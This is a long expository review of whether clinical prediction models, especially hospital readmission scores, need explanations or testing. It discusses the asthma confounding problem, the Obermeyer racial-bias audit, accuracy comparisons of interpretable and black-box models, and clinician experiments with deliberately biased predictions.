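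The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for relying on tests instead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London considers this normal. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved, whereas doctors often know only that a treatment helps.

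Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

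London also cites a readmission model for heart failure patients in which a negative cocaine test predicted a higher chance of return. Knowing this doesn't help anyone prevent a readmission, since nobody knows what the negative test indicates. He therefore doubts that understanding how a model works is worth much when its inputs aren't causes. He also calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for the accuracy they lose.

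The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, though. Doctors trust lithium because patients who take it do better. A good AUC shows only that a score ranks patients well, which is more like showing that a drug reaches the bloodstream. London accepts this and wants developers to compare a model with usual care in prospective trials that measure patients' outcomes. He also wants them to state which decisions they have tested it for, much as a drug label lists approved uses. The studies behind LACE, HOSPITAL and the Baltimore score measured predictive accuracy, not whether patients did better when staff used the scores.

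### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing a result that nobody can trace. Under their account, *computational reliabilism*, the belief is justified if the process behind the result gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software against known answers and real outcomes, from varying the model's assumptions to see whether its results hold up, from its record in earlier use, and from expert judgment.

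They also argue that explaining a black box only moves the problem to the software that explains it. If a hospital adds SHAP to the Baltimore score, the doctor has to trust SHAP too, which is just as hard to follow. The faulty explanations that listed sodium as a danger for nearly every patient show that this worry is realistic. But the argument doesn't apply to LACE, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma also waver about transparency. They present reliabilism as a way to do without it, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

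It isn't obvious what being right "most of the time" means for a risk score, because a patient with a 25% risk may or may not be readmitted, and neither outcome proves the score wrong. Reliability has to mean something like calibration, where predicted risks match readmission rates across a group of patients, and it can vary with the group. Epic's score ranked Duke's adult patients fairly well but was nearly useless elsewhere for patients sent home on intravenous antibiotics. A doctor treating a patient on these antibiotics could cite the Duke result to justify trusting the score or the other result to justify ignoring it.

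Even a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, though both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

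### Explanations that only seem to help

London, Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can do without explanations. Other critics think that explanations can make matters worse.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias for individual patients. A doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sound and falls back on intuition. If software highlights the kidney on a scan, for instance, the doctor may assume the model responded to the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same spot. Ghassemi and her colleagues see more use for explanations of a model's general behavior. They recommend testing models thoroughly on many different groups of patients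 rather than relying on explanations of single cases.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", because the stated reason need not be the actual one. Two nearly identical patients can get different explanations. Doctors may combine an explanation with what they already believe and become more confident without knowing any more about the model. After a mistake, the explanation can also mislead investigators about the cause. They urge regulators to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices and to worry less about whether the devices can be explained.

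Babic and colleagues make two concessions that are important for readmission. They accept that complex models may not do much better than simple ones when the data are well structured and the inputs meaningful, as in many patient records. They also favor interpretable models, even less accurate ones, when a score decides who gets something scarce, because the people who lose out are owed rules that were clear in advance. Their example is a kidney model that determines who can use a limited number of dialysis machines.

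Hospitals also use readmission scores to ration the scarce time of pharmacists and case managers. The same fairness argument applies here, though less strongly, because missing a follow-up call is much less serious than missing dialysis. A paper that argues against compulsory explanations therefore gives a hospital some reason to prefer LACE to the Baltimore score.

### Replies from people who want both

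In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should test every model thoroughly and can then decide separately whether it also needs an explanation. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine already expects specialists to understand some of their tools. For example, only trained staff may operate an X-ray machine, partly because it can fail in ways they need to control.

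Their best point against Ghassemi and colleagues is that a glucose result, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself, so a doctor may be able to judge whether it was a sensible reason for a score. This is true of many inputs to readmission models, but not all. A doctor can understand "Cocaine test: negative" and still not know why it predicts anything.

London made his case in the *Hastings Center Report*, which has also published a reply, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*. The reply argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand how a black box behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Researchers can measure whether it does, which would apply the critics' own standard to explanations. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends giving people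 the same predictions with and without explanations, then counting how often they catch errors and how often they rightly accept or reject the advice.

Others take a middle position. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which give staff reasons to rely on a system in their own setting instead of reasons for each result. Blackman (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. That case does not apply to a readmission score that a case manager reads before deciding what to do.

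### An audit that compared scores with illness

The best example of what testing can find comes from a score much like those used for readmission. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for care management, which offers extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex needs. At the study hospital, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile case by case.

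The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the number of active chronic illnesses among patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. A model that accurately predicted spending therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.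 When the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models the same way on the same kinds of input, changing only the outcome each predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
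|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million people. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

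The doctors who reviewed patients corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people at each score level.

### What a list of top predictors would have revealed

Suppose those doctors had also seen the main reasons for each score. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. A typical list might have shown high spending, heart failure and an expensive drug. These reasons could all have been accurate, and they would have looked sensible because sick people usually cost more.

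A Black patient and a White patient with the same score could have had identical attribution lists, and neither list would have shown that Black patients with that score were sicker on average. A doctor who kept seeing past spending at the top might have wondered whether the model predicted illness or cost. The list wouldn't have shown which, because an attribution lists only a model's inputs, and the outcome it predicts isn't one of them. The doctor could have learned the outcome from a sentence in the manual, but somebody would still have had to compare the scores with patients' health to find out whether the choice of outcome did any harm.

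A fully readable model could have had the same fault. If the developers had reduced the score to a ten-line point table but still trained it on cost, every line could have been accurate and reasonable.

The audit did depend on another kind of openness. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link all of this to medical records. Owners of commercial models rarely give outsiders that much. The choice of test also mattered. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, the one comparison on which the model looked fair.

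Readmission has some of the same weakness as cost, because patients who have trouble getting back to a hospital can look low-risk, and an accuracy test based on readmissions will count their low scores as correct. A hospital could run its own version of the audit by taking patients with the same score and comparing how ill those from different groups were at discharge.

### Why the asthma rule passes the usual test

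Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because medical records contained a separate measure of the patients' health. In the pneumonia case, the missing measurement is how patients with asthma would have done without intensive care, which most of them received.

Invented figures illustrate how this affects a test. Of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, 250 have mild pneumonia and 750 have severe pneumonia. Without intensive care, 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe cases would die, a total of 250 people. Doctors send 900 of the patients to intensive care, where 45 die. They treat the other 100 (90 mild cases and 10 severe) elsewhere, and 12 of those die. The hospital therefore records 57 deaths, a death rate of 5.7%. The rate is 10% among pneumonia patients without asthma, few of whom get intensive care.

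Developers usually test a model on records that they set aside before training. The patients in these *held-out* records went to the same hospitals and got the same care as the patients in the training records. Below, one model has learned the asthma rule, and the other correctly estimates the risk of treating patients with asthma without intensive care.

| Risk the model gives every patient with asthma | Deaths it predicts per 1,000 | Deaths in the held-out records | Average squared error |
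|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (the asthma rule) | 57 | 57 | 0.054 |
| 25% (risk without intensive care) | 250 | 57 | 0.091 |

The asthma rule is perfectly calibrated in this test, while the model that would be safe for deciding whom to send home looks badly wrong. The rule would also have a higher AUC, because the other model ranks patients with asthma as higher risk than groups that actually had higher death rates.

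Several stricter tests would miss the fault too. A larger sample from the same hospitals would only estimate the 5.7% more precisely. Testing at another hospital wouldn't help if doctors there also sent these patients to intensive care. Checking patients with asthma separately, usually a good way to find hidden errors, would again show 57 predicted deaths and 57 actual ones. A *silent trial*, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't see the results, would also miss the fault because care would continue as before.

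London replies, much as Caruana does about insurers, that the model is right about usual care and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. He adds that asthma is only the most visible case, since every patient's outcome partly reflects treatment. This is a good defense of testing in principle, but it also means that a hospital can't rely on the test it is most likely to have.

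### Tests that could catch it

A randomized trial could compare patients whose doctors use the score with patients whose doctors don't. Suppose each group has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 50 of them with asthma. If doctors followed the score and sent all 50 home, 12 or 13 of them would die instead of about 3. Total deaths in the group would rise from about 98 to about 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the score helped other patients, total deaths might even fall.

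Counting deaths among patients with asthma separately reveals the harm. But the researchers need a reason to single out asthma from hundreds of other conditions, preferably before the trial starts. Reading the model could give them that reason, and anyone who understood the asthma rule would refuse to randomize patients to it. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial.

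A second option is to look at patients who didn't get the treatment. In the example, 12 of the 100 patients with asthma who stayed out of intensive care died. That is higher than the 10% death rate for patients without asthma, so the rule points in the wrong direction. But 12% is less than half the true figure of 25%, because the patients doctors kept out of intensive care were mostly mild cases.

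A *causal analysis* tries to correct for that choice. It takes the death rate among untreated patients at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all patients with asthma:

risk without intensive care = (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 30%) = 25%

This gives the right answer, but the 30% comes from only ten patients, three of whom died. If the records didn't show severity, the analysis could do no better than 12%. If doctors had sent every severe case to intensive care, the formula would have no death rate for severe cases treated elsewhere. London suggests that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. In this example, it would also need to know each case's severity.

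Someone also has to tell the analyst that intensive care is what lowers the death rate. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that different causal accounts can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. The pneumonia team used expert knowledge to recognize the problem with the asthma rule. A causal analysis can measure a danger that a doctor suspects but is much less likely to find one nobody has thought of.

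### When a score changes the data used to check it

Once staff act on a score, even a good test becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model predicts a 25% readmission risk for each of 100 patients, and the hospital calls all of them after discharge. The calls prevent seven readmissions, so 18 patients return. Someone checking calibration would see 25 predicted readmissions but only 18 observed ones, and might conclude that the model overestimates risk.

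If the hospital then retrains the model on these patients, similar patients will score about 18% next year. With a cutoff of 20%, they will no longer get calls, and about 25 in 100 will return. The retrained model underestimates their risk because the patients in its training data were helped by the calls. This is the same mistake as in the asthma case, except that here the model's own scores prompted the care that lowered the readmission rate.

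If the calls had done nothing, 25 patients would have returned and the calibration would have looked perfect. A hospital that checks only its model's accuracy could therefore mistake a program that doesn't work for one that does, or the reverse.

A score can also make its own predictions come true. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, some will die for lack of treatment, and their deaths will look like correct predictions in the records. Under the asthma rule, by contrast, patients sent home would die more often than predicted, and only after those deaths would the mistake show up in the next year's data.

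Obermeyer and colleagues faced this problem in their audit, because care management might have improved the health measures they used to judge the score. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect, which was easier because the program had enrolled only 1.3% of their sample. At Duke, where staff marked a quarter of discharges red, such an effect would be harder to rule out.

The hospital can reduce the problem by recording who received which help, and by choosing at random whom to call among patients with similar scores when it can't call them all. The patients who aren't called then show what happens without a call. Choosing at random would be unacceptable for intensive care, but is much easier to defend for a phone call that may not work and that staff don't have time to make to everyone.

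## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

A hospital's main reason to accept a model that nobody can interpret is that it may predict readmission better. The hospital no longer has that reason if an interpretable model ranks the same patients just as well.

Caruana and colleagues compared interpretable and black-box models in their 2015 readmission study. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.7523, a random forest (the average of many decision trees) 0.7671, the GA2M 0.7833 and boosted trees 0.7835. The GA2M was therefore only 0.0002 behind boosted trees, the best black box. If the researchers had tried only logistic regression and boosted trees, they would have found a gap of 0.031 and might have attributed it to interpretability. Nearly all of that gap came from logistic regression's straight lines, which a GA2M replaces with curves.

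### Comparisons on the same patients

Comparing AUCs across studies is a poor way to judge which kind of model is better, because the choice of patients and outcomes can affect the AUC more than the choice of model. In *HealtheDataLab*, which covers children's readmissions, the AUC was 0.82 for unplanned readmissions and 0.88 when the researchers also counted planned ones. Hilton, Milinovich and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence*, used nearly 1.5 million stays at the Cleveland Clinic. These included 18,615 stays that ended in death, all counted as having no readmission. The model's inputs included where each patient went after discharge, so it could easily give these patients low scores, which would raise its AUC.

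Four newer studies, like Caruana's, tested several models on the same patients:

- Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, trained neural networks on whole patient records at two US academic hospitals.
- Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, gave the same data from 38 Japanese hospitals to four kinds of model.
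- Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe Comet, which Epic developed using the records of 118 million patients. Comet simulates a patient's future one event at a time, many times over. The share of simulated futures with a new admission within 30 days is the patient's risk.
- Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, used 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital from a public research database called MIMIC-IV.

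| Study | Test patients | Simpler model's AUC | Black box's AUC | Calibration | Tested at a new hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | 100,823 at one hospital | GA2M 0.7833 | Boosted trees 0.7835 | Not given | No, a later year |
| Rajkomar and colleagues | 21,751 stays at two hospitals | Regression on the HOSPITAL score's inputs, 0.70 and 0.68 | Neural networks, 0.77 and 0.76 | Curves only | No, each hospital had its own model |
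| Iwagami and colleagues | 118,074 discharges from 38 hospitals | Logistic regression 0.755 | Boosted trees 0.764 | Both overestimated high risks | No, a later year |
| Waxler and colleagues | 10,000 discharges | Best model trained only for readmission, 0.718 | Comet 0.770 | Good for the number of stays in a year | No, new patients from the same 310 health systems |
| Adisa | 62,285 admissions to one hospital | Logistic regression 0.675 | Boosted trees 0.696 | Poor for both | No, later admissions |

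Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.009 in Japan and 0.021 in Boston. Comet's lead of 0.052 is larger, and the models it was compared with included boosted trees and a neural network as well as regression. The lead depends on Comet's size, since a version with about an eighth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) reached only 0.723. Waxler and colleagues suggest that clinicians could read the simulated futures, which would show what Comet predicts for a patient but not which facts in the record led to that prediction.

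The calibration results don't favor either kind of model. Adisa used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a return, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Logistic regression scored 0.224 and the boosted trees in the table 0.217, but giving every patient the average risk of 18% would have scored 0.148. Both models probably did worse than this because training gave extra weight to patients who returned, which tends to raise all the predicted risks. A second version of boosted trees had a much better Brier score, 0.146, with almost the same AUC, 0.689. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoMoH* that most comparisons of models trained on health records use only AUC, which wouldn't reveal a fault like this.

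### How weak baselines widen the gap

Rajkomar and colleagues found the largest gap in the table, 0.07 to 0.08. But their networks had access to tens of thousands of facts about each patient, while the regression used only the few inputs of the HOSPITAL score. The gap therefore reflects both the additional information and the more complicated model.

*Effective hospital readmission prediction models using machine-learned features* makes it possible to separate the effect of more inputs from the effect of a different type of model. On the same patients, LACE had an AUC of 0.655, logistic regression with a larger set of hand-built inputs 0.747, and boosted trees with that same set 0.804. Of the 0.149 gain from LACE to boosted trees, 0.092 came from using a regression with more inputs. The remaining 0.057 is still a substantial advantage for boosted trees. It shrank to 0.030 when both models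 also received inputs from Word2Vec, software that turns words or codes into lists of numbers. But nobody can read those numbers as facts about a patient, so the improved regression was no longer interpretable.

A badly fitted regression can also exaggerate a black box's advantage. Iwagami and colleagues discuss a Californian study in which logistic regression had an AUC of 0.72 with 100 inputs but only 0.66 with 1,667, while a neural network reached 0.78. They suspect that the regression had *overfitted*, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the training data. Their own regression used LASSO, a penalty that shrinks weights and drops weak inputs, and its AUC rose from 0.720 with 102 inputs to 0.755 with 1,543. They had expected boosted trees' lead over the regression to grow with the number of inputs, but it fell from 0.020 to 0.009. Their neural network did worse than the regression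 in every comparison.

Adisa says the boosted trees match or beat LACE, but the LACE range of 0.60 to 0.68 comes from earlier publications, not from the Boston patients. The study's own logistic regression is the fairer comparison.

Few readmission studies have tried a model like GA2M. *Heterogeneity-Aware Regression with Nonparametric Estimation and Structured Selection for Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2025) cites a review in which 74.5% of studies used regression, as the main method or for comparison. It adds that researchers have rarely used functional ANOVA, a family of methods that, like GA2M, split a prediction into the effects of single inputs and small groups of inputs. Logistic regression has therefore usually represented all readable models, although Caruana's result suggests that it isn't the best of them.

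When researchers fit both kinds of model well on the same table of meaningful inputs, the black box's lead is probably between 0 and 0.03. The 0.057 lead over logistic regression shows that it can be larger, but nobody tried a GA2M on those patients.

### Where free text makes a difference

An interpretable model needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as diagnosis codes. A language model can use a sentence like "daughter staying until Friday, then alone" as written, but an interpretable model can use it only after someone has thought of a column for that information and converted the text into it.

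In 2023, researchers at New York University introduced NYUTron, a language model trained on notes from the university's hospitals. Its AUC for readmission was about 0.80, roughly 0.05 higher than that of boosted trees using LACE's four inputs. Here too, the boosted trees used far less information.

The university's later model is Lang1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, first tested existing language models without extra training. On four of five hospital tasks, including readmission, these models' AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Training on past patients with known outcomes helped a great deal. Lang1 beat general-purpose models given the same training, some of them 70 times its size, by 0.04 to 0.07 in AUC. It also worked on data from an outside health system, while none of the models in the table were tested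 on outside data. The study compared only language models, so it doesn't show how much less accurate a readable model would have been. The general-purpose models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Notes may add less when the other inputs are good. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) trained boosted trees on disease categories, laboratory results grouped by organ system and the ingredients of each drug. The model reached an AUC of 0.743 without notes, about the same as methods that use them. Adisa's boosted trees used the same database but only 26 inputs, with no laboratory results, and reached 0.696. The two studies may have chosen patients differently, but better inputs seem to have raised the AUC by more than the 0.021 Adisa gained by switching from regression to boosted trees.

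Datta and colleagues also compared their language-model system, which had an AUC of 0.845, with a weak baseline. In an earlier version of the work, *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), a neural network that used only structured data had an AUC of 0.559, barely better than guessing, so the comparison doesn't show how well a good model could have done without the notes.

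Scans would be even harder for an interpretable model to use, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. None of the readmission models in the table uses scans.

### From AUC to patients

Suppose again that a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 90 return within 30 days, and staff have time to help 100. The AUC alone doesn't determine how many of the 90 will be among the 100 highest scores, because two models with the same AUC can differ at the top of the ranking. A common simplifying assumption is that the scores of patients who return and of those who don't form two bell curves of equal width. Then

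AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The cutoff t that flags exactly 100 patients satisfies

90 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 910 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 100

The first term is the number of returning patients that the model finds.

| Comparison | AUCs | Returning patients found among 100 flags | Extra found by the black box |
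|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M and boosted trees, Caruana and colleagues | 0.7833 and 0.7835 | 33.0 and 33.0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression and boosted trees, Iwagami and colleagues | 0.755 and 0.764 | 29.5 and 30.6 | 1 |
| Logistic regression and boosted trees, Adisa | 0.675 and 0.696 | 21.2 and 23.2 | 2 |
| Best rival and Comet, Waxler and colleagues | 0.718 and 0.770 | 25.4 and 31.3 | 6 |
| Logistic regression and boosted trees, *Effective hospital readmission prediction models using machine-learned features* | 0.747 and 0.804 | 28.6 and 35.7 | 7 |

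If about 27% of readmissions are preventable, an estimate Duke's team cited, then fewer than two of the six extra patients Comet finds would have preventable readmissions. A health system with 20,000 discharges a year would find about 120 extra patients, including about 32 with preventable readmissions. That gain is worth having if the help those patients receive works.

The hospital could also make up the difference by having staff help more patients. Under the same assumptions, the model with an AUC of 0.718 would find as many returning patients as Comet if staff could help 135 people instead of 100. To close the gap in Boston, staff would need to help about 112.

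Adisa's results show why two models should be compared at the same number of flags. Each model had its own cutoff. Per 1,000 admissions, logistic regression flagged 388 patients and found about 108 of the 181 who returned, while boosted trees flagged 408 and found 116. Some of the eight extra patients were found because boosted trees flagged 20 more people. Both lists were also too long for most discharge teams, since few could give extra help to 400 of every 1,000 patients.

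When few patients return, a model with a high AUC can still waste a lot of staff effort. In Datta and colleagues' data, about 4% of patients returned. Their system flagged 79% of them, but only 13% of the patients it flagged returned. For every 1,000 patients, staff would have to help about 245 to reach 32 of the 40 who would return.

### Using a black box to build a readable model

Developers can use a black box to improve a readable model, so a hospital may not have to choose between the two. Yan (2026) tried this with the records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or older, to predict who would have a fall or related injury within a year. The black box was a random forest, and the readable model was a Cox regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate how soon an event is likely to happen. SHAP attributions showed which inputs the forest barely used, where risk didn't rise in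 a straight line, and which inputs affected each other. Software turned these findings into suggested changes to the Cox model.

The method dropped 15 of the 59 inputs, allowed curves for age, frailty, body mass index and neighborhood deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on four other inputs, such as a past stroke. The concordance index, a version of AUC that takes account of when events happen, rose only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.719. The method helped more when the researchers started with all 409 available inputs. Concordance rose from 0.713 to 0.722, while the number of weights to check fell from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme, also improved, from 0.846 to 0.952.

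In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) replaced the black box with a *nomogram*, a chart on which a doctor adds up points to get a risk. Their software varies one or two inputs at a time and averages the black box's predictions over real patients' values for the other inputs. This produces a curve for each input and a grid for each pair. A regression then chooses and weights these curves and grids to fit the patients' actual outcomes. Like many post-hoc explanation methods, this one can also be used on a model whose inner workings are secret.

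The team built nomograms from five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant, including neural networks, boosted trees and an existing point score. They trained the models on transplants up to 2016 and tested them on those from 2020 to 2022, when far more patients were in intensive care before their transplant. The original models had AUCs of 0.619 to 0.646. The nomograms used between 9 and 30 terms, and their AUCs ranged from 0.003 lower to 0.011 higher than the originals. To pass the team's test, a nomogram had to keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original AUC exceeded 0.5, which allows a loss of about 0.015 for a model at 0.646. All five passed, but only two of the five did when shortened to between 5 and 11 terms.

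The black boxes were unnecessary for accuracy. An explainable boosting machine, the same kind of model as Caruana's GA2M, reached 0.647 when the team trained it directly on the patients' outcomes. Conversion makes more sense for a hospital that already relies on a black box and wants to keep what that model has learned, but it doesn't remove the model's other faults. Every model in the study, interpretable or not, ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients.

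### Why readmission is hard to predict

Even a model that predicted every patient's risk exactly would not have an AUC of 1.0. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% chance of being readmitted and the other half have a 15% chance, and a model assigns each patient the correct risk. Three-quarters of the patients who are readmitted come from the higher-risk half, but so do 47% of those who aren't. The model's AUC is therefore 0.64, and a more complicated model using the same information could not improve on it.

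New information could improve a model's accuracy. Suppose that half of the patients in the group with a 15% risk live alone and have a risk of 25%, while the other half live with someone and have a risk of 5%. A model that includes whether patients live alone would have an AUC of 0.71. A simple model could use this information just as well as a complex one.

Hospital records often leave out facts that affect readmission, such as whether patients can afford their medication, take it as prescribed or have a way to get to the clinic. Other causes, like a fall on the stairs, are partly due to chance. This would explain why very different models often predict readmission about equally well. *Machine learning based readmission and mortality prediction in heart failure patients* describes neural networks with AUCs of 0.618, 0.62 and 0.676, the lowest from a study of more than 300,000 patients. *A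 machine learning model to predict the risk of 30-day readmissions* cites two comparisons in heart failure in which neural networks beat logistic regression by only 0.022 and 0.005. At the Cleveland Clinic, Hilton and colleagues found that inputs beyond the ten most important added nothing to overall accuracy, and that training on 300,000 stays instead of the full data lowered the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.75.

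Comet's AUC was still rising with model size, which suggests that the limit is higher than these studies imply. Its records follow patients across 310 health systems, so they can include earlier admissions to other hospitals that a single hospital's records would lack. Some of Comet's lead over single-hospital models may come from this wider history, which an interpretable model could also use.

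## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a spurious predictor

A hospital that uses a black-box score may hope explanations will let staff catch its mistakes. If the score depends on a spurious predictor, a doctor who sees that predictor in the explanation could disregard the score. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving people faulty predictions, with and without explanations.

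### A biased model for respiratory failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest such test with clinicians. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

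The clinicians judged two patients unaided, with 73.0% accuracy, and six more with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased version predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. With the biased model, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

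The table shows how far accuracy moved from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians who recognized that the model was biased could have ignored it and kept their accuracy near 73%. Instead, accuracy fell to about 62% without heat maps and 64% with them. The interval for that 2.3-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have slightly reduced accuracy, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the loss, but they clearly didn't recover all of it.

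*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in arguing that verifying a model is safer than explaining it. But accuracy fell at least as far without explanations, so the trial does not show that the heat maps made clinicians worse. On the averages alone, the heat maps look mildly useful. With them, the model would improve clinicians' accuracy overall if fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased like this (4.4 × 0.67 ≈ 9.1 × 0.33), compared with about a fifth without them. The confidence intervals are too wide for a hospital to rely on that difference.

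Heat maps are also hard to interpret. A doctor who sees color over the ribs has to work out that the model is responding to thin bone, that thin bone indicates age, and that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. A line reading "age over 80" would be much clearer, but many doctors might still accept age as a predictor because older people get pneumonia more often.

### Wrong antidepressants with reasons attached

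In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) used written reasons instead of heat maps. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Each clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

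Each participant chose five times unaided and twelve times with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were bad, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a placebo sentence saying that the model used diagnosis codes, four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or relevant prescribing rules, such as choosing a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

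| Explanation | Accuracy with a good recommendation | Accuracy with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without a recommendation. When the recommendation was bad, accuracy was lowest with the list of four facts, the only format that did significantly worse than no recommendation. But the interval for the list (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps heavily with the interval for a bad recommendation without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345), so the study doesn't establish that adding the list reduced accuracy.

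The experiment also didn't test whether anyone could find a spurious predictor, because there was no model. To reject the venlafaxine, a psychiatrist had to know that it was a poor choice for this patient. The experiment shows what can happen when advice is wrong and the explanation contains no clue to the error. The same could easily happen with a readmission score, since a list of five accurate reasons may leave out the one that caused the error.

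### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

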